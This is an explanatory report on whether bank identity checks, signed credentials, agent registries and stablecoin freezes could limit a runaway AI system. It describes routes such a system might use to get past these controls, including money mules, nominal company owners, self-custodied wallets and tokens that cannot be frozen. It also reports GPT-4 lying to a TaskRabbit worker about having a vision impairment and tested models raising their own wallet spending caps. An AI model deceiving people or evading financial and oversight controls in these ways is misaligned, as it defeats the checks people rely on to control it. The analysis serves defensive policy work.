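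AISI also warns that the tasks are simplified, and that in real conditions a system would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. If it needed six steps and succeeded at each 60 percent of the time, it would complete all six only about 5 percent of the time (0.6⁶). It could try again after a failure, but a bank could notice each failed application.

Later studies have focused on self-copying rather than money. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested whether agents would copy themselves to other machines while an automated process kept shutting down their services. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) covers models that spread by hacking, and notes that a runaway version of a leading model would also need to take or recreate its own weights and find much more hardware. Neither study tested banks' identity checks.

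The best public evidence on identity checks is therefore more than a year old. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes. Arbel and colleagues put that task length at nearly five hours for the best models by early 2026, and models have kept improving since. Banks should assume that current models would do better on RepliBench's identity tasks than the summer 2025 models did.

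A model may not need to pass an identity check itself if it can get a person to do so, and recruiting a person may be easier than faking an identity. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes a 2023 test in which the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had helped to set this up, however, and solving a puzzle is a much smaller favour than opening a bank account.

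### What an account-opening check proves

A bank that opens accounts online often asks for a picture of an identity document and a selfie or short video, then compares the details with other records. If everything matches, the bank has good evidence that the identity existed that day and that someone presented it. It has weaker evidence that the identity belonged to that person, and almost none about who will control the account a week later.

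Some fraudsters alter a real document or invent one. BCG's *How Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams* describes criminals who apply for credit with synthetic identities and fake documents, withdraw the money and stop paying. A synthetic identity often combines real details, such as somebody's Social Security number, with invented ones. AI makes convincing images cheaper to produce, and agents can fill in many applications at once.

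A selfie is meant to show that the applicant is the person in the document. But if a fraudster generates both the face and the document, the two will match. The comparison is useful only if the bank can check at least one of them against something the fraudster doesn't control, such as a government record.

A money mule lets someone else move money through a genuine account. The mule applies with a real document, their own face and a correct address, so the bank identifies the customer correctly. The mule then follows the other person's instructions or hands over the login.

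Official US figures show that identity fraud is common, but not how much of it involves AI. In an analysis published in January 2024, FinCEN found that about 1.6 million of the suspicious activity reports filed in 2021, or 42 percent, were related to identity. These reports covered $212 billion of suspicious activity. They record suspicions rather than proven crimes, and they predate today's image generators. FinCEN warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly in identity documents, but it gave no total.

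### Digitally signed identity documents

On 8 September 2026, FinCEN (2026) and the staffs of the US bank regulators confirmed that banks and credit unions may verify a new customer with a mobile driver's licence or another government-issued *verifiable digital credential*. This kind of document is much harder to forge. It is a set of personal details that the issuer has digitally signed and tied to one device. The holder unlocks it with something she knows, such as a PIN, or with her face or fingerprint.

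When an applicant presents a mobile licence, the bank checks the state's signature using the state's public key. An association of US motor vehicle departments runs a service that supplies these public keys, according to Biometric Update's *Federal regulators say mDLs can be used for bank identity checks*. An image generator can't produce the state's signature, however well it draws the licence. Because the credential depends on a key in the applicant's phone, a thief who copies only the file can't use it on another phone.

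Mondaq stresses that checking a signature is fundamentally different from judging a picture of a licence, which banks could already do. The US standards agency NIST and 29 partners from industry and government have built a demonstration of a bank checking a signature while opening an account online. NIST published a first draft of its technical guide in March.

The guidance allows banks to accept these credentials but doesn't require them to. As long as a bank also accepts a photograph of a passport, a forger can submit one of those instead. Refusing photographs would prevent this, but it would also shut out honest customers whose state offers no mobile licence or who have no suitable phone. A bank could instead set lower payment limits on accounts it opened with weaker evidence.

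Checking the signature also won't reveal a mistake by the issuer. If someone deceives the state into issuing a licence in a false name, the licence will still pass as genuine. Biometric Update's *FinCEN digital credential guidance leaves banks responsible for identity assurance* cites advice from Anderson Insights that a bank must still consider any signs of fraud, whoever issued the credential. For a privately issued credential, the bank must also make sure the issuer authenticates people as strictly as the bank would. Mondaq adds that the guidance leaves open how banks should treat foreign credentials and what standards apply when an issuer revokes one.

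Signed credentials could also reduce the supply of stolen identities. Coin Center's *Comment to FinCEN on AML/CFT Programs* argues that collecting and keeping sensitive personal data can itself create fraud risks. Coin Center, which campaigns for cryptocurrency users, wants regulators to encourage portable credentials and methods that prove one fact about a person without revealing the rest. The group has an interest in lighter identity rules, but its point about stored data is sound, because a thief who steals a bank's passport images can use them to apply for accounts elsewhere.

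### Companies with a nominal owner

A company can disguise an AI system well because the company can hold an account in its own name. For example, a student might accept $500 to become the sole owner and director of a small company and sign the bank's form, then give the company's login to an AI system that runs the business.

The student exists, his licence is genuine and he owns the shares. The form also names him as the person who controls the company, which is false in practice because he makes no decisions. The bank has no easy way to discover this. If it calls him, he can say that he is in charge.

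There is also no truthful way to complete the form for a company that no human directs. Mao and colleagues observe that KYC rules are based on the assumption that account holders are human, so it is unclear who the customer is when an agent controls an account and makes transactions on its own. They warn that criminals could exploit this by sending money through a chain of agents to hide the beneficial owner.

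According to Holland & Knight, FinCEN's proposal of 17 November 2026 would let banks get ownership information from third parties instead of from the company, as long as the company certifies that the information is accurate. A bank that consulted an outside database might catch a company that lies about who owns it, but not the student's company, because every record would correctly name the student.

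The proposal would also let a bank rely on a company's original certification when the bank's own procedures call for an update, as long as the bank knows of no reason for doubt and the company's representative confirms, orally or in writing, that nothing has changed. An AI system with access to the company's email could write that confirmation, and one with a convincing voice could give it by telephone.

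FinCEN has asked for comments, due by 19 January 2027, on whether banks should consider the "continuing accuracy" of ownership information as well as its reliability. The two would differ if a person founded a company honestly and later left software to run it, since the original certification would have been reliable but would no longer describe who was in control. Investigating every company would be expensive, because the rule covers about 8 million new accounts a year by FinCEN's original estimate. A bank could concentrate on new companies with one owner, no employees and large payments for computing power, though many honest start-ups fit that description too.

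### Proof of personhood

*Proof of personhood* shows that a unique human being is taking part, without revealing who they are. In a typical scheme, an issuer checks, in person or with an eye scan, that an applicant is human and hasn't enrolled before, then gives her a credential. She can then prove to a website that she holds one. The website can recognise the same credential if she tries to open a second account, but can't use it to follow her to other websites.

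These schemes mainly defend against *Sybil attacks*, in which someone creates many fake identities to gain influence or money. Chan, Wei and colleagues mention a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming songs he had generated from fake accounts. If each account had required a different person, he would have needed many helpers.

The anonymity of proof of personhood is of little use to a bank, which has to know its customers' names. A signed driver's licence provides much of the same protection against duplicates, since a state normally issues one licence per person. Proof of personhood could be more useful on freelance websites and other services that don't ask for a legal identity. If they required it, our runaway translator would need a human's help to find clients, even before it needed a bank account.

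The credential proves that a person took part at one moment. That person may have enrolled honestly and then let an AI system use the credential, and the website would receive the same information as if the person were using it.

### Registering agents or giving them a legal form

Other proposals would require identifying the agent as well as the person. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a bank would admit only registered agents, each traceable to a responsible person or organisation. The paper predicts that each organisation that adopts this rule will put pressure on others to register their agents.

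Requiring an AI agent to name a person responsible for it would exclude a runaway system that admits to being an agent but can't name anyone. A system that poses as a human customer would avoid the requirement unless the bank could detect that it was software.

People who run agents on their own computers would also need a way to register them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. But unless the service identified each applicant, a runaway system could register as easily as a hobbyist. One registration could also cover a thousand agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that many copies of a model can run at once, and that nobody can enforce a limit of one copy per identity without tying the identity to particular hardware.

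Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It is meant to provide both "thin" identity, which links an AI's action to a human, and "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with its own goals. AI systems would run the A-corp, and it could own property, make contracts and be sued, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give other AIs narrower permissions. Ordinary company law doesn't fit this well. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

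For a bank, the main advantage of an A-corp, a company run by AI, is that it could truthfully state that software runs it and name its human owner, instead of naming a student who controls nothing. The bank could then set limits to match. If the A-corp harmed someone, a court could take the company's money even if the owner had none. Arbel and colleagues expect this to influence the AI systems that run the company, because paying damages would leave them with fewer resources for their own goals.

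That incentive is weaker if an AI system can keep its money elsewhere, such as in a mule's account or a self-custodied wallet. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. Even if the law required A-corps, the student could own one for $500, just as he owned an ordinary company.

The remedies stop different kinds of deception:

| Remedy | Forged document | One fraudster with many invented identities | Willing mule | Nominal company owner |
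|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed government credential | Stops it, if the bank accepts nothing weaker | Stops most of it, on the same condition | No effect | No effect |
| FinCEN's ownership proposal | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps only if outside records contradict the company |
| Proof of personhood | Stops it if no real person will enrol | Stops it at any one service | No effect | No effect |
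| Agent registry | No effect unless it checks documents better than the bank | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| A-corp | No effect unless its registry checks owners better than the bank | Little effect | No effect | Names the owner and gives courts assets to take |

### When a willing person lends an identity

None of these remedies stops a willing mule, a person who knowingly lends an identity. The checks establish that a person exists, is unique, holds a genuine licence and agrees to open the account, all of which is true of a willing mule. The bank needs to know whose instructions the mule will follow afterwards, and no document records that. A fingerprint check at the opening doesn't help either, because the mule can provide the fingerprint and then leave.

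Chan, Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own scheme. People could lend an AI's ID, or pass on whatever they had obtained with it, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. They think some people would hesitate because the borrower could damage the ID's reputation. A bank customer has a similar reason not to lend her account, since she may lose it and face prosecution. But a mule who needs $500 today may not give those risks much weight, and may not know that the borrower is an AI system.

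Identity checks do more to limit how large a runaway system can grow than to keep it out. Suppose that renting the hardware for one copy costs $20 an hour, or $175,200 a year, and that a bank closes each borrowed account after $20,000 has passed through it. To keep one copy running, the system would need nine people a year to lend it their accounts, and given time it could probably find them.

Growing to the size that METR describes would be harder. Suppose the system steals $200 million a year, which is at the low end of METR's estimate, and pays each lender $500. At $20 an hour, the money would pay for about 1,140 copies before the cost of lenders. That cost depends heavily on how soon the banks act:

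- If they close each account after $20,000, the system needs 10,000 lenders and pays them $5 million, or 2.5 percent of what it steals.
- If they close each account after $2,000, it needs 100,000 lenders and pays them $50 million, or 25 percent.

The prices and limits are invented, and a real system might move its money in other ways. But even at 2.5 percent, it would have to recruit 10,000 people a year, any of whom might talk to the police. Closing suspicious accounts sooner makes this much harder. Checking documents more carefully makes no difference, because the people lending their accounts have real documents. When a bank closes a borrowed account, it should ask the person who lent it for the recruiter's identity and share the answer with investigators, since the same recruiter may have approached thousands of others.

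An abandoned agent can use an account that its owner opened honestly years ago, so it doesn't need to borrow an identity and the check at opening can't exclude it. The bank could instead ask the account holder to confirm once a year, with her face or fingerprint, that she still wants the agent to have access. If she doesn't respond after several reminders, the bank could reduce the agent to read-only access and try to find out what has happened to her. This would catch the agent of a customer who had died or lost interest, but it would also interrupt payments for some customers who were ill or travelling. It would not catch a paid mule, who could confirm every year as long as she was still being paid.

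## What remains controllable when payments bypass banks

An AI system that no bank accepts can still have a cryptocurrency wallet, because nobody has to approve one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary finance, where software cannot deal with anyone until an institution has opened an account and checked who is behind it. On a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain, a program needs only a key to transact. Control over its payments then depends on the other companies involved and what the law requires of them.

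### From a random number to a payment

To create a wallet, software picks a very large random number, the private key. From this it calculates a public key, and from the public key a shorter string, the wallet's address. This takes less than a second, and no one has to give a name. Anyone can send money to the address, but only someone with the private key can send it on.

Suppose an agent creates a wallet this way. Its owner buys $5 of USDC, Circle's stablecoin, at an exchange and sends it to the address. The agent then wants a weather forecast from a server that charges one cent and uses the x402 protocol:

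1. The agent requests the forecast.
2. The server replies that payment is required, and gives the price, the token it accepts and the seller's address.
3. The agent uses its private key to sign an authorisation to move one cent of USDC from its own address to the seller's. The authorisation works only once and soon expires.
4. The agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
5. A *facilitator*, usually a company, checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
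6. The program that runs USDC on the blockchain checks the signature and changes the two balances.
7. The server sends the forecast.

The facilitator cannot redirect the money because the signature covers the payee and the amount. According to Galaxy, a cryptocurrency investment firm, facilitators never hold the funds or control the keys.

Card fees give agents a reason to pay this way even when banks don't block them. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard US online card fee of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, which would be about 30 times the price of the forecast.

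### How much agents really buy

Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, counts $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, an average of about 26 cents. But any script can follow the same seven steps, and people can pay themselves. Hodge, who writes for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, therefore narrows the total down:

- Without self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remains.
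- Payers that could plausibly be agents account for at most 7.5 percent of that, or $1.9 million.
- Payers that meet a stricter test account for 0.6 percent, or about $150,000. They kept up the pattern for months and had either registered as agents or paid more than one seller.

Both tests count only payers whose amounts vary. They would miss an agent that buys the same one-cent forecast every hour, so the true share could be higher. Even so, Hodge estimates agents' spending at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026.

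Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, followed the money instead. They examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced who had funded each group of wallets and whether the money ever left the group:

| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money circulates in a closed loop | 21.2 percent | 54.1 percent |
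| Internal: the payer's and seller's wallets belong to one linked group | 63.8 percent | 16.8 percent |
| Unattributed: the money reaches someone outside any known group | 15.0 percent | 29.1 percent |

Three wallets made about 27 million of the 136.7 million payments to themselves, mostly in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. Such traffic is cheap to produce because the network fees were roughly a quarter of a cent per payment, or about $356,000 in total, and the facilitators paid them.

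An internal payment isn't necessarily fake, because a company that hosts wallets might be moving money for real customers. And an unattributed payment may be between two wallets whose common owner the researchers didn't find. Ling and colleagues can therefore say only that genuine independent trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached sellers in Coinbase's public catalogue. The range is too wide to measure the market, but it does show that the number of payments is not a measure of adoption.

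The catalogue had 25,163 listings for Base, but they led to only 811 different recipients, and 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more.

Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* says that Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, reported more than 100 million agent transactions on Base. Chainalysis attributed a sharp early increase to the launch of a token called PING. According to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, Chainalysis also found that payments above $1 had grown from about 49 percent of the value to about 95 percent by early 2026, and took this as a sign that use was moving beyond small experiments. That inference is weak if more than half the value was fictitious, since someone can send $100 to their own wallet as easily as one cent. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground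 up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, which is much lower than Hodge's unadjusted total.

All these counts could also miss some agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer that the payer authorised by signature. Ling and colleagues identified x402 payments partly by checking whether a known facilitator had submitted them. Without that check, the number of payments on Base rises by less than 3 percent, but their value rises more than 17-fold, to $772 million. Nobody knows how much of the difference came from agents.

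### Who can see or stop a payment

A payment that bypasses banks still involves other companies, and most of them can see or stop something:

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Its customer's identity and the addresses the customer deals with | Refuse to convert the money | Identify customers and report suspicion |
| Stablecoin issuer | Every blockchain transfer of its token, but usually only its direct customers' names | Freeze or destroy tokens | Obey lawful orders and check direct customers |
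| Wallet host | Its customer's identity, balance and payments | Refuse to sign a payment | Much the same as an exchange |
| Facilitator | Both addresses, the amount and often the purpose | Refuse to submit the payment | Unsettled |
| Merchant | What the agent buys and the address it connects from | Refuse the sale or require identification | Obey sanctions, but usually no duty to identify buyers |
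| Computing provider | The account that rents the machine, and its network traffic | Shut down the machine | Usually no duty like a bank's |
| Anyone reading the blockchain | Addresses, amounts and times | Trace the money but not stop it | None |

The public record is most useful when combined with an exchange's files. The three wallets that paid themselves got their first money from the exchanges Binance and Gate. Ling and colleagues could see this but not who owned the wallets. An investigator with a court order could ask the two exchanges which customers had sent the money. The trail is harder to follow if the owner has moved money between several blockchains or used a *mixer*, a service that pools many people's money to hide where it came from.

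A wallet host, a company that keeps its customers' private keys, can enforce a spending cap if the agent can't raise the cap itself. Most of the models tested with Circle's wallets did raise it at least once. A company that only writes wallet software can't enforce a cap, because each user keeps the key.

The facilitator may know more than a bank does about what an agent is buying. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), every x402 payment carries a web address, a description and a reason in readable text, which both the seller and the facilitator receive. This could help expose an agent that buys stolen passwords, but it could also reveal that somebody's agent has been buying reports about a disease. One facilitator handled 64 percent of the x402 payments on Base, so its refusal to process payments would inconvenience many agents, but they could still switch to another facilitator or pay the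 network fee and submit the transfer themselves.

A computing provider has the most direct control over a runaway agent because it can switch off the machine the agent runs on. Unlike banks, cloud companies have not traditionally had to identify their customers, although the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that they identify foreign ones. An agent running on its owner's laptop doesn't need a cloud company unless its AI model runs in the cloud.

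### Freezing a stablecoin

USDC accounted for 99.6 percent of the value of x402 payments in Hodge's data, so its issuer, Circle, could freeze almost all the money that agents hold for such payments. A stablecoin's issuer controls the program that records who owns the tokens, and can block an address from sending or receiving them. It doesn't need the wallet's private key or the owner's name.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 will require issuers to be able to freeze tokens involved in illicit activity, even in the self-custodied wallets of people they have never dealt with, according to Mondaq's *The GENIUS Act And Financial Crimes Compliance*. Issuers must also obey any "lawful order" to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or block their transfer. The order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, be open to review or appeal, and identify the tokens or accounts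 "with reasonable particularity", according to Mondaq's *GENIUS Act*.

An order to freeze "every wallet belonging to an unsupervised AI agent" would therefore fail. Someone must first work out which addresses the agent uses, and the issuer may have little duty to look. In April 2026, FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, proposed rules that would require issuers to report suspicious activity in the *primary market*, where customers buy tokens from the issuer or redeem them, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). An agent that pays a seller is trading in the *secondary market*, where tokens already issued change hands. Lawful orders would cover that market too, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). An issuer would thus have to freeze an agent's wallet when ordered to, but would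 not have to report the agent's suspicious payments to third parties.

The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, when issuing a payment stablecoin without federal or state authorisation becomes unlawful. Exchanges and similar companies have until 18 July 2028 to stop dealing in non-compliant stablecoins, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued its final rule on matters such as reserves and redemption. The rules on money laundering, sanctions and customer identification were still proposals in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). The April proposal would take effect a year after regulators finalise it, so its duties could not begin before November 2027.

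Freezing also has practical limits. Creating another address is free, and an agent can move its money in seconds while investigators are still preparing an order. North Korean hackers used more than 125,000 wallets to launder part of the nearly $1.46 billion stolen in February 2025, according to the Financial Action Task Force's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), which uses "unhosted" to mean self-custodied.

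An agent could also switch to a token that nobody can freeze. FATF suggests that sanctioned Iranian organisations may move to tokens such as DAI, which has no freeze function, after the issuer of another stablecoin, USDT, froze tokens linked to them in 2025. The GENIUS Act may not prevent this, because it defines a payment stablecoin as one whose issuer must redeem it for a fixed sum, and some tokens have no issuer that promises this. But the seller must also accept the token, and nearly every merchant in Hodge's data asks for USDC.

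### Who the rules apply to

FATF's standards place duties on businesses that exchange, transfer or safeguard cryptocurrency for other people. They generally do not cover people who pay each other directly from wallets they control themselves, or companies that only supply wallet software or devices. FATF calls these direct payments a key vulnerability because no business is responsible for identifying the people involved or reporting suspicious activity. But it expects an exchange to collect information about the sender and the recipient when a customer sends cryptocurrency to such a wallet or receives it from one.

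FATF's March 2026 report also encourages countries to use issuers' technical powers. The strictest is an *allow-list*, under which a token moves only between approved addresses. A Swiss financial institution plans a stablecoin of this kind, which self-custodied wallets can use only after a bank or a regulated cryptocurrency company has verified the holder. A runaway system could use such a token only if it found a person to lend it an identity. FATF warns that an allow-list could also drive away people who simply want privacy. The report's advice is not binding, and issuers more often use a *deny-list*, which blocks an address only after someone has linked it to a crime or a sanctioned organisation.

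*Decentralised finance* (DeFi) consists of services, such as trading and lending, that run as programs on a blockchain. FATF applies its standards to such a service if a person or company has control or sufficient influence over it, for example through the power to change the program. In its July report on DeFi, FATF (2026) says that many services that call themselves decentralised fit this description. It also tells banks and exchanges not to deal with services that make it impossible to meet the standards. But 132 of 143 jurisdictions had not yet applied the standards to DeFi, and only two had licensed or registered such a service.

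These rules give different answers depending on how an agent operates:

- *On a company's platform*, where the company holds the keys and signs payments for its customers, the company is the regulated party. It has to know who its customers are, whether they or their agents give the instructions.
- *On a private machine*, where a woman's agent holds its own key and buys things for her, there is usually no regulated party. She is acting for herself. If she used the agent to move other people's money as a business, the duties would fall on her.
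- *Across many operators*, the answer depends on who controls what, and there may be no single party to regulate.

The last arrangement can become complicated, as in the software from the company Virtuals that Mao and colleagues describe. One agent hires another, and a program on the blockchain holds the payment. A third agent, the *evaluator*, judges the work, and the program then pays the seller or refunds the buyer. Different people might run the three agents, using AI models from different companies. If an attacker takes over the evaluator, the buyer could pay for work that nobody did, even though the program and the buyer's agent both worked as designed. A regulator would probably begin with whoever can change the program, but that person may know nothing about the buyer or the seller.

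According to Gong, the legal principal is always a person or an institution, however many services the agent uses, so a court knows whom to look for. This doesn't help if the principal is dead or unknown, or if an AI system copied itself to a new machine without anyone's permission. FATF's test has the same weakness because it depends on finding a person or company in control, and an AI system is neither.

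### Whether bank checks still matter

One view is that decentralised payment makes bank checks irrelevant. The runaway translator from the previous section could ask its clients for USDC and use it to pay for data and computing power without ever needing a bank, since some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency. FATF describes criminals and sanctioned states that already buy goods with stablecoins. North Korean organisations have used USDT in deals for military equipment and for copper to make munitions, and drug traffickers use stablecoins to pay overseas suppliers of chemicals. FATF adds that there is little data on how often people buy ordinary goods and services with stablecoins.

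A legitimate agent cannot do much of its work this way yet, because the customer is paid in dollars and her electricity company probably bills in dollars too. The x402 market is also very small compared with what a runaway system would need. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier, running one copy for the 280 days that Ling and colleagues studied would cost $134,400, so the $188,000 they traced to catalogued sellers would not have paid for two copies.

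Theft could bring in far more. FATF reports that two attacks on DeFi services in April 2026, which investigators attribute to North Korea, took more than $570 million. An AI system that stole on that scale would already hold cryptocurrency, so it would not need a bank or an exchange to get started. The theft would also attract investigators, who could ask issuers to freeze any stablecoins they traced.

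Bank checks still matter because the economy as a whole needs ordinary money, but they can miss a participant who never needs it. Suppose the translator pays a hosting company $20 in USDC for an hour of computing. The hosting company owes its staff and its electricity supplier dollars, so it sells the USDC at an exchange. The exchange identifies the hosting company, a legitimate business, and sends the dollars to its bank. The exchange and the bank have both carried out their checks properly without identifying the translator.

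The need for ordinary money therefore exposes the seller to scrutiny, but not necessarily the buyer. The checks would reach the translator only if the hosting company had to identify its customers, or if investigators traced the USDC back from the hosting company to an exchange where somebody had bought it. If the translator's clients had bought their USDC honestly, the trail would lead to those clients, who may know the translator only by an invented name.

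Bank checks remain effective for people who start with money in a bank, which includes nearly all of a bank's own customers. They do little against an AI system that both earns and spends in cryptocurrency. Requiring computing providers to verify their customers' identities would probably do more against such a system than stricter rules for banks, because it still needs a computer to run on even if it has no bank account.

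### Whether bank blocks push agents into cryptocurrency

If banks refuse customers' agents, some customers might put money in a wallet for an agent to spend. We cannot yet tell from the x402 figures whether this is happening. x402 payments reached 8.7 million in the week of 17 August 2026, up from under 1 million a week in March, according to the newsletter Cryptopolitan (2026). JPMorgan and the others acted about two months later, so their blocks did not cause the increase. That week's payments totaled only $367,950, or about 4 cents each, and some were probably artificial.

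The two kinds of payment also serve different purposes so far. Agents use x402 mainly to buy data and computing services for a few cents, which few people would do by bank transfer. If a bank turns away a customer's agent, she can't pay her electricity bill through x402 unless the company accepts it. She is more likely to pay the bill herself or look for a bank that allows agents.

Savings are easier to move. An agent seeking a return above 0.1 percent could transfer a customer's money to an exchange and buy stablecoins. The OCC's final rule removes the simplest reason to buy them by banning issuers from paying interest just for holding a stablecoin. But the OCC dropped a proposed presumption against certain payments through affiliates and related companies, and will judge such arrangements case by case, according to National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule*. DeFi lending services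 may also offer a return. The customer would give up deposit insurance, and she would have no bank to refund her if her agent sent the money from a self-custodied wallet to a thief.

The bank would also no longer see what the agent does. If a customer sends $500 to an exchange, her bank sees one transfer, even if her agent then uses the money to make 50,000 one-cent purchases. This is safer than giving the agent her bank password, because she could lose no more than $500. But the bank could offer her the same protection, and still see the payments, by giving the agent its own credential with a $500 limit.

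Banks could check whether blocking agents moves some of the risk to where banks can't monitor it. They know which customers' agents they turned away in October, and they can usually recognise transfers to the large exchanges. If those customers have since sent much more money to exchanges than similar customers at banks that still admit agents, the blocks are probably having this effect.
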